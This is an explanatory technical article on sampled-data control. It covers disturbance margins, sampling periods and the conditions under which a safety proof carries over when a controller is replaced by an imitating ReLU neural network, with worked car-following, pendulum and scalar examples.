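# Disturbance margins and sampling periods: when a safety guarantee survives a change of controller

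## What do a disturbance bound and a sampling period have to do with safety?

A digital controller steers a physical system by reading its state at regular intervals and choosing a control input, such as a braking force or a motor torque, after each reading. The time between readings is the sampling period, written τ. The physical system keeps changing during that time, as a car keeps rolling between measurements. *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (Niu, Zhang and Clark, 2021) defines a sampled-data system as one whose dynamics evolve continuously while its control input changes only at discrete time steps.

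Between readings, nothing corrects the effect of wind, road slope or other drivers. Engineers call these influences disturbances and try to prove that the system stays safe under every disturbance up to some bound. The longer the sampling period, the further a disturbance of a given strength can push the system before the next reading. A safety proof has to allow for that push, and many proofs allow for more than the disturbance requires. The extra margin is useful when someone replaces the controller in the proof with one that behaves almost the same, such as a neural network trained to imitate it, because small differences in control affect the system much as a disturbance does.

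### The system, the controller and the hold

The usual model is a differential equation with an added disturbance:

ẋ = f(x, u) + w, with |w| ≤ w̄.

Here x is the state (a list of numbers such as positions and speeds), ẋ is its rate of change, u is the control input, and f is the engineer's model of the physics. The bars denote the largest absolute value among the coordinates. The disturbance rate w̄ is measured in state units per unit of time. The disturbance w may take any value within this bound at any moment, including the worst one, with no probabilities attached.

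Adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps its distance from the car ahead, is a standard test case. Let D be the gap in metres, v the follower's speed and u its acceleration. The leader drives at a nominal speed v₀ but may deviate from it by up to w̄:

Ḋ = v₀ − v + w, v̇ = u.

*Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) treats the leading car's speed as uncertain in the same way, and adds rolling resistance and air drag. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control with Road Grade Preview and V2V Communication* (2018) instead treats the force on the leading car as the disturbance. The worked example uses v₀ = 20 m/s, w̄ = 1 m/s, τ = 0.5 s and a braking limit of 3 m/s².

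A state-feedback controller is a function κ that assigns an input to every state. On a computer, it usually runs with a zero-order hold, which means that it computes κ(x) from the latest reading and keeps that input constant until the next one. Between readings, the input is therefore based on an out-of-date state. Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, call the difference between the last reading and the present state the sample-and-hold error. It is zero at each reading and can grow until the next, but it cannot exceed (M + w̄)τ, where the speed bound M is the largest value of |f(x, u)| over all allowed states and inputs. For a car model with steering, Liu (2019), in *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*, gives M = 1.5574. At a period of 0.2, the state can move by up to about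 0.31 between readings even without a disturbance.

### Safe sets and invariant sets

A safety specification defines a set of states that the system must never leave. For the two cars, *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) requires D ≥ 1.8v, a time headway of at least 1.8 seconds. This is the "half the speedometer" rule, under which a car travelling at 90 km/h stays at least 45 metres behind the car ahead. According to *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018), the safety part of the ISO standard for adaptive cruise control also requires a minimum time headway whenever the leading car is close, and it requires control inputs to stay within their limits.

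A state can satisfy such a rule even when no control input can prevent a violation. Suppose the follower drives at 25 m/s exactly 45 m behind the leader, and the leader slows to 19 m/s. The surplus s = D − 1.8v, which must not fall below zero, starts at zero and changes at the rate v₀ − v + w − 1.8u. Even under full braking, this rate is 20 − 25 − 1 + 5.4 = −0.6 m/s, so the car breaks the rule at once.

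A proof needs a set without such traps. A set is robustly invariant if the state, once inside, never leaves it under any disturbance within the bound. *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* (2021) separates this property, which concerns a system whose controller is already fixed, from its controlled version, which only requires that suitable inputs exist. In the example, adding a speed limit of 24.4 m/s to the headway rule produces a set that is robustly invariant under a crude controller that brakes fully above 19 m/s and otherwise holds its speed. At 24.4 m/s the worst-case rate of change of the surplus s is 20 − 24.4 − 1 + 5.4 = 0, and at lower speeds s can only grow or stay level. Real designs use more carefully chosen sets of this kind. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026),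 for example, requires a spacing of at least a fixed standstill distance plus a multiple of the speed. The standstill distance exceeds the vehicle's length, so every state in the set is free of collisions.

The safe set comes from the rule book, while the invariant set depends on the brakes, the disturbance bound, the controller and how long the controller holds each input. *An Adaptive-Sampling Control Framework for Constrained Linear Systems with Robust Safety Guarantees* (Schutz, Vallon and Borrelli, 2026) studies linear systems whose controller holds an input for N time steps. It looks for the largest set from which some held input keeps every intermediate state within the constraints and returns the state to the set after N steps. If N′ divides N, the set for N lies inside the set for N′, because a controller with the shorter hold can always repeat its input and also gets fresher measurements.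 A car close to a constraint may therefore have to move away from it before its controller can safely update less often.

### The sampled view

Much of the theory drops the continuous motion and keeps only the states at the readings. The system becomes a collection of transitions. There is a transition from x to x′ under input u if the system, starting at x with u held for one period, can arrive at x′ under some allowed disturbance. Liu defines transitions this way, as do Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*. One state and one input usually lead to many possible successors, because the disturbance can take many courses. For the two cars the transitions have a closed form:

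v′ = v + uτ, D′ = D + (v₀ − v)τ − uτ²/2 + d, with |d| ≤ w̄τ.

At 20 m/s, with a gap of 36 m and no acceleration, the next gap can be anything from 35.5 to 36.5 m. The rule still requires 36 m, so any smaller gap violates it. If the controller brakes at 0.49 m/s² for the whole half-second, every possible next state is safe.

For a plain safe set, checking a specification in this view takes a single step. We choose a set inside the safe set, compute all successors of its states under the controller and every allowed disturbance, and check that they land in the chosen set again. *A Set-Based Approach for Robust Control Co-Design* (2023) states this as a necessary and sufficient condition for robust invariance, and repeating the step extends it to all later readings. Richer requirements, such as reaching a region and then staying there, need more than this check. Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in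 *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, write the requirement as a second transition system. The controlled system satisfies it if each of its states has a partner in the requirement, and each of its transitions has a matching transition there that ends in a partner state. Computer scientists call this relation simulation, a different sense of the word from running a model on a computer.

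Checking safety only at the sampling instants can miss violations between them. When the car is travelling at 25 m/s, 45 m behind the leader, full braking leaves a surplus of at least 0.075 m at the next reading, so the one-step check passes. Yet 0.2 seconds into the period, the surplus can be −0.06 m. The headway rule is robustly invariant with a speed limit of 25.15 m/s if it is checked only at the readings, but the crude controller needs the lower limit of 24.4 m/s if the rule is checked at every instant. Bahati and colleagues note that discrete-time designs in general guarantee safety only at the sampling instants. Guaranteeing it between them takes extra tools, such as barrier functions.

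### Disturbance as a rate and as a displacement

With sampling, disturbance can also be measured as a single jump of the state after each undisturbed period, instead of a push that acts all the time. The per-period margin δ is the largest such jump under which the specification still holds. To represent these jumps, wherever the system has a transition to some state, Ferlez and Shoukry add transitions to every state within distance δ of it. If the enlarged system satisfies the specification, the original satisfies it with margin δ.

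The disturbance rate w̄ and the margin δ have different units. For the gap, w̄ is in metres per second and δ is in metres. You can infer little about one from the other until you know the sampling period. The two are easy to confuse in the literature because Liu uses δ for a bound on the rate, while Ferlez and Shoukry use it for a displacement.

To convert one into the other, one needs to know how the system treats small differences. A Lipschitz constant bounds how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. For the model f, it is a number L such that

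|f(x, u) − f(y, u)| ≤ L|x − y|

for all relevant states x and y and every input u. Its unit is one over time. A large L means that two nearby states may move apart quickly.

Now start two copies of the system at the same reading with the same held input. One copy, z, follows the model exactly. The other, x, also feels the disturbance. At any moment two things can drive them apart: the disturbance, at a rate of at most w̄, and the distance r = |x − z| that has already opened, at a rate of at most Lr. So r grows no faster than Lr + w̄. Grönwall's inequality turns this bound on growth into a bound on size. In words, a distance that grows no faster than L times itself plus a constant stays below the solution of the equation in which it grows at exactly that rate. As a formula,

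|x(t) − z(t)| ≤ e^{Lt}|x(0) − z(0)| + w̄(e^{Lt} − 1)/L.

Howard (2025), in *The Gronwall Inequality*, proves the inequality by moving the term Lr to the left-hand side, multiplying by e^{−Lt} so that this side becomes the derivative of a single product, and integrating. *Grönwall's inequality*, in the Mathlib library for the proof checker Lean, contains a machine-checked version that includes the case L = 0, where the second term is w̄t.

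The two copies start together, so the first term vanishes. After one period the disturbance has displaced the state by at most

δ ≈ w̄(e^{Lτ} − 1)/L.

For short periods, this is close to w̄τ, with a relative difference of about Lτ/2. Liu's car model has L = 1.2674. With a disturbance rate of 0.1, the two expressions compare as follows.

| Period τ | w̄τ | w̄(e^{Lτ} − 1)/L | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
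| 0.02 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 101% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 358% |

The formula gives an upper bound that can be loose. The two cars have L = 1 per second, so for τ = 0.5 s the bound on the displacement is 0.65 m. The true maximum is 0.5 m, because an error in the gap does not feed back into anything else. Reissig and colleagues avoid this looseness by replacing the single number L with a matrix that records which coordinate influences which. For the two cars, their bound is exactly 0.5 m.

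Liu's proof also contains a conversion in the opposite direction, from a displacement to a disturbance that can produce it. If the displacement δ is spread evenly over the period τ, a disturbance of rate δ(1/τ + L) is always enough to produce it, provided the disturbance can act on every coordinate. In Liu's model, with rate 0.1 and period 0.2, the disturbance can therefore produce every displacement up to 0.016 and none above 0.023.

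All of this relies on the hold, which gives both copies the same constant input, so the controller's steepness doesn't matter. Ferlez and Shoukry instead let the controller react continuously within the period and use τ only to mark off the transitions. L then has to cover the model and the controller together, so it is larger when the controller reacts sharply to small changes of state.

### Perturbed controllers

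A perturbed controller replaces another controller and computes slightly different inputs. It may be a neural network trained to imitate the original, a network repaired by changing some weights, a network compressed to fit on a small processor, or the original formula in rounded arithmetic. The controller error ε is the largest difference, over the relevant states, between the inputs that the original and its replacement compute for the same state.

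If the replacement controller in the two-car example brakes at 2.9 m/s² where the original brakes at 3.0, then after half a second the gap is 1.25 cm shorter and the speed 0.05 m/s higher. Together these differences reduce the surplus by about 10 cm. A small change in the leader's behaviour could have reduced it by as much. The transfer theorem is based on this similarity and gives the condition under which the margin covers the error.

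In *Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Architectures for Control of Nonlinear Systems*, Ferlez, Sun and Shoukry (2020) trained a neural network to imitate a controller. They first used a synthesis tool to design a zero-order-hold controller that brings an inverted pendulum into a given region and keeps it there. They then trained the network on 8,400 pairs of states and inputs recorded from that controller. In simulations from two starting states, the network met the same specification, but these runs don't prove that it would do so from other starting states.

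The same experiment shows how the word "sampling" can mislead. Ferlez and colleagues obtained their 8,400 pairs by "uniformly sampling the state space", which means drawing training data. The sampling period τ is how long the pendulum moves before the controller measures its state again. Niu and colleagues also use both a sampling period and a finite set of data samples in one problem statement. More training data may reduce ε, but it does not shorten τ.

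## When does a guarantee survive replacing the controller?

A controller can satisfy a safety specification so narrowly that a slightly different controller violates it. In the earlier example of two cars 36 m apart, braking at 0.49 m/s² satisfies the headway rule at the next reading by only about 2 mm in the worst case. A replacement controller that brakes at 0.48 m/s² in the same state can miss the rule by 8 mm. The proof for the original controller therefore does not cover the replacement, even though no passenger would notice the difference of 0.01 m/s².

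The proof fails because it covers only the original system's transitions. For each transition from x to x′, it shows that the specification has a matching move from a partner y of x to a partner of x′. With the replacement controller, the system starts from the same x but arrives at a slightly different state x″. Every state has a partner, so x″ does too, but the proof doesn't show that the specification allows a move from y to that partner. Ferlez and Shoukry give this as the reason for requiring a margin.

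Ferlez and colleagues proved in 2020 that a safety guarantee survives replacing the controller if the margin is large enough, and Ferlez and Shoukry extended the result in 2021. Roughly, the transfer theorem is that if the original controller satisfies the specification with per-period margin δ, and the replacement ends each period with the system within δ of where the original would have left it, then the replacement also satisfies the specification. The main task is to find how small the controller error and the sampling period must be for the second condition to hold.

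### Satisfaction with a margin

The theorem needs an exact meaning for "satisfies the specification with margin δ", and Ferlez and colleagues introduced a relation called abstract disturbance simulation for this purpose. It builds on the enlarged system described earlier, restricted to a bounded set X of states. The specification simulates the controlled system under disturbance δ if states of the two can be paired so that:

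1. every state of the controlled system has at least one partner in the specification;
2. partners are at most δ apart;
3. whenever x and y are partners and the enlarged system can move from x to x′, the specification can move from y to some partner of x′.

The word "abstract" refers to the displacement, which needs no physical cause. It may stand for wind, a measurement error or a different controller.

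The second condition is too loose for the theorem. It makes the definition weaker than ordinary simulation of the enlarged system, in which partners are the same state, though Ferlez and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. Suppose the controlled system has the single state 0 and the specification has the single state 0.1, each with a transition to itself. With δ = 0.1, all three conditions hold, although the system never visits the only state that the specification allows. The proof requires partners to be the same state, so from here on "margin δ" includes that requirement.

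There is a second gap at the edge of X. The enlarged system contains only those displaced states that lie inside X. A replacement controller might push the state out of X altogether, where the transition system has no states and the guarantee has no content. To exclude this, the theorem assumes that the original controller is δ,τ positively invariant. Consider the band of states in X that lie within δ of its boundary. The original controller must meet three requirements:

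- it keeps every trajectory that starts in X inside X;
- it moves every state in the band out of it, towards the interior, by the end of one period τ;
- it never lets a state that is outside the band enter it.

With such a controller, the state always ends a period more than δ from the boundary, so a displacement of δ cannot move it outside. Ferlez and colleagues stated the theorem without this assumption in the first version of their paper (April 2020) and added the assumption in the December revision.

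### The proof, step by step

Let κ be the original controller and κ̂ its replacement. Two copies of the system start at the same state x₀. The first, x(t), follows κ, and the second, x̂(t), follows κ̂. Both controllers react continuously during the period, and the model has no separate disturbance term.

The proof uses four constants. The speed bound M is familiar. K_cont is a Lipschitz constant of the original controller, so it limits how sharply the input changes from one state to another. K_x and K_u describe the physics:

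|f(x, u) − f(y, v)| ≤ K_x|x − y| + K_u|u − v|.

K_x is the constant L of the previous section, and K_u measures how strongly a difference in input affects the rate of change of the state. μ is an allowance for the difference between the inputs that the two copies receive at the same moment. The proof splits μ into three equal parts.

**The original controller varies little over a short distance.** Let η = μ/(6K_cont). If two states are at most 2η apart, the inputs κ gives them differ by at most 2η·K_cont = μ/3.

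Neither copy can move faster than M, so if τ ≤ η/M, which is the same as τ ≤ μ/(6K_cont·M), both stay within η of x₀ until the end of the period.

**The inputs therefore stay close.** At any time t in the period, the difference between the two inputs is at most

|κ̂(x̂) − κ(x̂)| + |κ(x̂) − κ(x₀)| + |κ(x₀) − κ(x)|.

The first term compares the two controllers at the same state, so it is at most the controller error ε. Each of the other two terms is at most μ/3 by the first step. If ε ≤ μ/3, the total is at most μ. Comparing κ(x̂) with κ(x) directly would give a smaller total of 2μ/3, because x and x̂ are at most 2η apart.

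**Grönwall's inequality bounds the gap at the end of the period.** Let r be the distance between the two copies. It starts at zero and grows no faster than K_x·r + K_u·μ. This is the growth bound for a disturbance from the previous section, with K_u·μ in place of the disturbance rate w̄. Ferlez and colleagues use the simple form of the resulting bound,

|x̂(τ) − x(τ)| ≤ K_u·μ·τ·e^{K_x·τ},

which is a little larger than the sharper expression K_u·μ(e^{K_x·τ} − 1)/K_x.

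**If the two controllers' next states differ by at most δ, the original proof already covers the replacement's transition.** If the right-hand side is below δ, the replacement's next state x̂(τ) is within δ of the original's, and it lies in X by positive invariance. The enlarged system therefore has a transition from x₀ to x̂(τ). Since x₀ was arbitrary, every transition of the system under κ̂ is also a transition of the enlarged system. The enlarged system satisfies the specification, so the system under κ̂ does too.

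Put together, the 2020 theorem has three numerical conditions:

ε ≤ μ/3, τ ≤ μ/(6K_cont·M), K_u·μ·τ·e^{K_x·τ} < δ.

A bound over one period is enough, even though small errors may add up over thousands of periods and the two controllers may eventually steer the system along quite different paths. The comparison starts again at every reading, with both copies placed at the state that the replacement has actually reached. The original guarantee covers a displacement of up to δ in every period, in any direction and in any sequence, so it covers the displacements that produce the replacement's path.

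The theorem uses all of δ to cover the change of controller, so the replacement satisfies the specification but has no margin left for a second replacement or a gust of wind. An engineer can keep a margin of δ − δ₁ by making the gap smaller than required, at most δ₁. When a physical disturbance of rate w̄ acts at the same time as the change of controller, δ must also cover the disturbance. The growth rate in the fourth step becomes K_x·r + K_u·μ + w̄, and the speed limit in the second step becomes M + w̄.

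Positive invariance, by contrast, requires a period long enough for the original controller to move the state out of a band of width δ. Ferlez and colleagues point out that the two requirements are compatible when the margin is small. The longest τ that the theorem allows shrinks in proportion to μ, while the margin that it requires shrinks roughly in proportion to μ². For a small enough μ, this longest period is therefore long compared with the time needed to cross the band, provided that the original controller drives the state inwards at some minimum speed near the boundary.

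### What changed in 2021

The 2020 conditions tie the sampling period to the allowance μ through the speed bound. Ferlez and Shoukry removed this tie. Their condition is

K_u·μ·τ·e^{(K_x + 2K_u·K_cont)·τ} < δ.

It contains no M and no separate upper limit on τ. Instead of confining both copies to a small region around x₀, the newer proof lets them drift and accounts for the way in which a gap between the states produces a further gap between the inputs. At each moment the input difference is at most

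|κ̂(x̂) − κ̂(x)| + |κ̂(x) − κ(x)|.

The first term is at most the replacement controller's Lipschitz constant times r, and the second is at most ε. K_cont has moved into the exponent because the feedback through the controller now appears there.

The meaning of μ also changed. In 2020 it was three times the permitted controller error, but in the 2021 proof it is the whole controller error over X, so μ = ε. Using the old meaning in the new formula overstates the required margin by a factor of three.

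The printed exponent has a factor of 2 where the proof supports a 3. The replacement network that Ferlez and Shoukry construct in the same proof can have a Lipschitz constant of up to 3K_cont, three times the original controller's, so the exponent should be (K_x + 3K_u·K_cont)·τ. The printed condition is still sufficient under the slightly stronger assumption that the controller error stays below ε in a strip of width δ around X as well as inside X. One can then compare the two controllers at x̂ instead of x, so the argument uses the original controller's Lipschitz constant instead of the replacement's, and K_x + K_u·K_cont is enough.

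In the two-car example, let the leader travel at 20 m/s, and let the follower's speed stay between 15 and 25 m/s and its acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s². Then M = 5 and K_x = K_u = 1. Suppose the original controller has K_cont = 0.5, so it changes its braking by at most 0.5 m/s² when the gap changes by a metre or the speed by a metre per second. Let the replacement have an error of 0.1 m/s².

Under the 2020 conditions, the smallest possible allowance is μ = 0.3, which permits a period of at most 0.02 s and requires a margin of 0.006. Longer periods require a larger μ. At 0.5 s, μ has to be 7.5 and the margin 6.2, so the specification would have to hold despite a jump of 6.2 m in the gap and 6.2 m/s in the speed at every reading. The corrected 2021 condition requires a margin of 0.17 at 0.5 s. At 0.02 s it requires 0.002, a third of the margin required under the 2020 conditions.

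If a controller holds its input constant for the whole period, the two inputs differ by at most ε throughout, and the calculation is even simpler because it no longer involves K_cont.

### From controller error to network size

The main aim of both papers is to determine, before training, how large a neural network must be, rather than to certify a given replacement controller. Engineers usually pick the number of layers and units by experience or trial and error, and a network that is too small may be unable to represent any adequate controller.

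The papers consider networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(z, 0) for a weighted sum z of their inputs. Such a network computes a continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces, and the part of the state space under one piece is called a linear region. A network with more regions can follow a curved controller more closely, but in an ordinary network it is hard to tell how many regions a given number of units can produce.

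Ferlez (2019), in *AReN*, introduced an architecture without this difficulty, originally for networks that imitate predictive controllers of linear systems. It relies on an older mathematical result, by which every continuous function made of flat pieces is a maximum of minimums of affine functions:

κ̂(x) = max over i of ( min over j in sᵢ of ℓⱼ(x) ).

Each ℓⱼ is one of the affine functions that make up the pieces, and each set sᵢ lists the functions that appear in one of the minimums. For example, a cruise controller that coasts below 19 m/s, brakes progressively above it and never brakes harder than 3 m/s² has three pieces. Its lattice form is max{min{0, 19 − v}, −3}.

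ReLUs can compute the maximum and minimum exactly. The larger of two numbers a and b is (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2, and the smaller is (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2. Two units compute the sum, since z = max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0), and two more compute the absolute value, since |z| = max(z, 0) + max(−z, 0). For longer lists, the network compares the numbers in pairs and repeats this with the results until one number remains. This gives a two-level lattice network that, with suitable weights, can represent every function with at most N linear regions. The network's size depends only on N.

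The remaining step is to find an N large enough for every original controller with Lipschitz constant K_cont. Ferlez and colleagues lay a grid of cubes with side η over X. In the middle of each cube, they set the approximation to the control input that the original controller gives at the centre. They fill the gaps between these plateaus with flat pieces whose values lie between the values of the neighbouring plateaus. The original varies by at most μ/3 between neighbouring centres and the points around them, so the approximation has an error of at most μ/3, as the first half of the proof requires.

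The number of pieces depends on the grid and not on the particular controller. For n state variables and m inputs, the 2020 theorem asks for

N ≥ m · ( n! · Σₖ 2^{2k−1}/(n − k)! ) · (ext(X)/η)^n,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to n and ext(X) is the largest width of X along any coordinate. In two dimensions, the factor in brackets is 20. Each square of the grid has four strips along its sides, with one piece each, and four small squares at its corners, with four triangles each. This count is generous, because neighbouring squares share their strips and corners. Counting each shared part once, and adding the plateau itself, gives only seven pieces per square.

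Ferlez and Shoukry use a more economical construction with n! pieces per cube. Their size formula is

N ≥ m · n! · ( ⌈ext(X)/η⌉ + 2 )^n, with η = μ/(3K_cont),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and μ is now the controller error itself. Both formulas grow exponentially with the number of state variables. With the constants of the first row in the table below, but six state variables instead of two, the 2020 formula gives about three billion regions and the 2021 formula about 190 million.

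### The pendulum figures

Ferlez and colleagues applied their formula to an inverted pendulum, a half-metre rod that a motor has to balance upright. With their parameter values, the angle θ from the upright position obeys

θ̈ = 19.6 sin θ − 16 θ̇ + 4u cos θ,

where the torque u lies between −6 and 6. The set X is a box in which the angle and the angular velocity each range from −1 to 1. The table gives their published figures. It also has a column of margins recomputed from this equation, for which K_u = 4 and K_x ≈ 47 inside the box.

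| μ | Permitted error μ/3 | Period τ | Published δ | Recomputed δ | Linear regions N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.117 | 0.0098 | 0.8694 | 0.022 | 235 |
| 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.0083 | 0.5287 | 0.015 | 320 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.0069 | 0.3039 | 0.0095 | 460 |
| 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.0056 | 0.1610 | 0.0058 | 720 |
| 0.15 | 0.050 | 0.0042 | 0.0749 | 0.0031 | 1,280 |
| 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.0028 | 0.0275 | 0.0013 | 2,880 |

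As the theorem predicts, the replacement can be cruder, with fewer regions, when the original controller has a larger margin. For the same controller errors, the 2021 formula reduces the number of regions from 235 to 128 in the first row and from 2,880 to 800 in the last.

The published margins are 20 to 40 times larger than the printed equation requires. They would fit a system with K_u ≈ 67 and K_x ≈ 135. The theorem still holds when the margin is too large, but it is harder to apply because the original controller has to achieve that margin.

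No controller can make the box in this example invariant, with or without a margin. When the pendulum is at an angle of 1 with a positive velocity, no torque can stop it from leaving the box in the next instant. Even if it is at rest at that angle, it falls outwards, because gravity accelerates it at 16.5 rad/s² and full torque counters only 13.0 rad/s².

The stronger assumption of δ,τ positive invariance is even further from being met. In the first row, the band of width 0.8694 along the boundary covers the whole box except a central square in which angle and velocity lie between −0.13 and 0.13. The original controller would have to bring every state in the box into that square within 9.8 milliseconds, but the angle can change by less than 0.01 in that time because the angular velocity is at most 1. The published δ also exceeds the largest possible change of angle in every other row.

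The assumed Lipschitz constant is also too small. The grid widths used for the table come from η = μ/(6K_cont) with K_cont = 0.1. With this constant, the controller's torque can differ by at most 0.2 between opposite sides of the box. Balancing gravity takes a torque of −4.1 at an angle of 0.7 and 4.1 at −0.7, so a controller that pushes the pendulum back from both sides has to be far steeper. Near the upright position, gravity contributes 19.6θ to the acceleration and the motor contributes 4u, so the torque has to change by more than 4.9 per radian to stabilise the pendulum there.

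This constant strongly affects the result. With K_cont = 4.9 and μ = 0.35, the 2020 formula gives about 564,000 regions instead of 235, and the sampling period falls to about 0.0002 seconds. The 2021 formula gives about 129,000 regions at the same controller error.

Ferlez and colleagues simulated a 400-region network that imitated a zero-order-hold controller, but the theorem assumes that the original controller is Lipschitz continuous and reacts throughout the sampling period. The two successful runs therefore illustrate how the method gets from a region count to a network that balances a pendulum, but the theorem does not apply to them.

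The theorem would apply with a different choice of X. Around the upright position, a linear controller with a slope above 4.9 drives the state inwards at every point on the boundary of a suitably tilted small ellipse. At the ellipse's largest angle the velocity is already negative, which is not true of the box. The theorem then holds for a sufficiently small margin, but this requires a steep controller, a fine grid and a large network.

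### Suitable weights exist, but training may not find them

Even when all its assumptions hold, the size result guarantees only that some set of weights makes a network of the computed size satisfy the specification. The proof derives these weights from the original controller's values at the centres of the grid. Training relies only on data and an optimisation method, which may settle on other weights. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a trained network satisfies the specification, even if the network is large enough.

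The size result also assumes that an original controller exists, though nobody has to produce it. Ferlez and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a designer needs only K_cont, δ and a few constants of the physics. But if the designer guesses K_cont so low that no controller that flat can do the job, the calculation still gives a network size, without a guarantee and without revealing the mistake.

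The first half of the proof is more useful for a network that already exists, because it applies to any replacement whose error is small enough, whatever its architecture. An engineer who knows the original controller and its margin can train a network of any size, even one much smaller than the formula's N, then establish a bound on ε over the whole of X and check the conditions. A small average error on the 8,400 training examples would not be enough, because the network may deviate further at the states between them.

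## How do the disturbance margin and the sampling period trade off?

The transfer theorem compares two controllers that both react continuously during a period. With a zero-order hold, a replacement that matches the original exactly at every reading still deviates from it between readings, because the replacement's input is held constant while the original keeps reacting. The margin has to cover this deviation as well as the controller error.

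To bound the staleness, let the original controller κ act continuously on one copy of the system, and let the replacement κ̂ hold the input κ̂(x₀) on another copy that starts at the same state. At time t the two inputs differ by at most

|κ̂(x₀) − κ(x₀)| + |κ(x₀) − κ(x(t))| ≤ ε + K_cont·M·τ.

The original's state moves by at most Mτ within a period, so its input changes by at most K_cont·M·τ. Holding the input is therefore equivalent to a controller error of at most that size. The growth bound from the previous section gives the requirement

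K_u(ε + K_cont·M·τ)·τ·e^{K_x·τ} ≤ δ.

To compare different periods, write the margin as δ = rτ. From here on, r is a rate, in state units per unit of time, and no longer the distance between two copies. Solving for the controller error gives

ε ≤ r·e^{−K_x·τ}/K_u − K_cont·M·τ.

For very short periods, the tolerated error is close to r/K_u, the margin rate converted into units of input. The factor e^{−K_x·τ} reduces it because a difference that arises early in the period has time to grow before the next reading. The last term is the reduction due to holding the input constant, and it is largest for a steep controller on a fast system, where the original controller would have changed its input a lot during the period.

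In the two-car example, K_x = K_u = 1, M = 5 and K_cont = 0.5. Suppose the original controller has a margin rate of r = 1, so at a period of 0.1 s the specification still holds if the gap jumps by 0.1 m and the speed by 0.1 m/s at every reading. The formula allows a controller error of up to 0.65 m/s² at 0.1 s and 0.32 m/s² at 0.2 s. The allowed error falls to zero just below 0.3 s, because the staleness uses up the whole margin.

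This limit is conservative because the input is up to date at the start of the period and becomes most out of date only at the end. Averaging over the period halves the last term and raises the limit to 0.49 s.

If the margin also has to cover a physical disturbance of rate w̄, the tolerated error becomes

ε ≤ (r·e^{−K_x·τ} − w̄)/K_u − K_cont·M·τ.

If the leading car's speed can deviate by an extra 0.3 m/s, the tolerated error at 0.1 s falls from 0.65 to 0.35 m/s².

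*Safe Event-triggered Gaussian Process Learning for Barrier-Constrained Control* (2024) shows the drawback of holding the input between readings, using a simulated controller that learns part of the system's dynamics while running. It uses constraint tightening, designing for a smaller safe set so that the state stays inside the original one between readings. At a sampling period of 0.01, the tightened design kept the state visibly away from the safety threshold and sometimes reversed the sign of the input. As the period fell, the distance from the threshold shrank until the result was almost the same as under continuous control.

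### Why a fixed margin per period misleads

δ has to be recomputed for each sampling period τ. In the rearranged condition of Ferlez and Shoukry, the permitted spacing of the network's grid is proportional to δ/τ, so if δ were held fixed, shortening the period would appear to allow an ever coarser network.

In the two-car example, δ = 0.1 is the margin used above for a sampling period of 0.1 s. At a period of 0.01 s, the same δ appears to tolerate a controller error of 9.9 m/s². But the car's acceleration lies between −3 and 3 m/s², so two controllers can differ by at most 6 m/s². The formula would therefore certify every possible controller, including one that always accelerates towards the leading car.

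The mistake is to assume that the original controller could still have this margin. A displacement of 0.1 every hundredth of a second amounts to a push of 10 units per second, and the controller would have to undo it just as fast. The theorem rules this out through δ,τ positive invariance, which requires a state on the boundary of X to be at least δ inside by the end of the period. The state can travel at most Mτ in that time, so

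δ ≤ Mτ.

With a sampling period of 0.01 s, the two cars can therefore have a margin of at most 0.05. A controller reaches this limit only if it can drive the state straight inwards at full speed from every point of the boundary. A fair comparison between sampling periods either recomputes δ for each period or keeps the rate r fixed.

### An example with an exact answer

The bounds above rely on worst-case constants. To see how much they give away, take a system simple enough to solve exactly:

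ẋ = x + u + w, u = −3x.

Without control, the state moves away from zero. The controller reads the state once per period and holds the resulting input until the next reading. The state must stay between −1 and 1. A replacement controller may add an error of up to ε to the input. This error enters the equation in the same place as the disturbance w, so only the sum q = w̄ + ε matters.

Let φ = e^τ − 1. This is the displacement that a constant push of size 1 produces in one period, and it slightly exceeds τ because the system amplifies what has already accumulated. Starting from x₀, the next reading is

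x(τ) = (1 + φ)x₀ − 3φx₀ + φd = (1 − 2φ)x₀ + φd,

where d can be any number between −q and q. The state stays in the safe set at every reading exactly when

|1 − 2φ| + φq ≤ 1.

This simplifies to q ≤ 2 for φ ≤ 1/2 and to q ≤ 2/φ − 2 for larger φ, so the largest tolerable sum is the smaller of 2 and 2/φ − 2.

The value 2 comes from the edge of the safe set. At x = 1 the system pushes outwards at rate 1 and the controller pushes inwards at rate 3, which leaves 2 for disturbance and error. Sampling more slowly does not reduce the tolerable sum until φ reaches 1/2, at τ = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. At that period an undisturbed state lands on zero at the next reading, wherever it started. With longer periods it overshoots to the other side, and the tolerable sum falls quickly. At τ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 a state that starts at 1 lands on −1 and then returns to 1, so the system cannot tolerate any disturbance or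 error.

Safety between readings follows from the same formula, with φ replaced at an intermediate time t by e^t − 1, which lies between 0 and φ. The expression |1 − 2φ| + φq is convex in φ, so its graph between two points never rises above the straight line joining them. It equals 1 at the start of the period and is at most 1 at the end, so it cannot exceed 1 in between. The two-car example showed that other systems can satisfy a rule at every reading and still violate it between readings.

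The table compares the exact result with a bound based on Lipschitz constants. Its second column gives the per-period margin δ = 1 − |1 − 2φ|, which is the largest jump the sampled state can absorb when nothing else disturbs it.

| Period τ | Margin δ | Largest w̄ + ε, exact | Largest w̄ + ε, Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 1.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.62 |
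| 0.167 | 0.36 | 2 | 0 |
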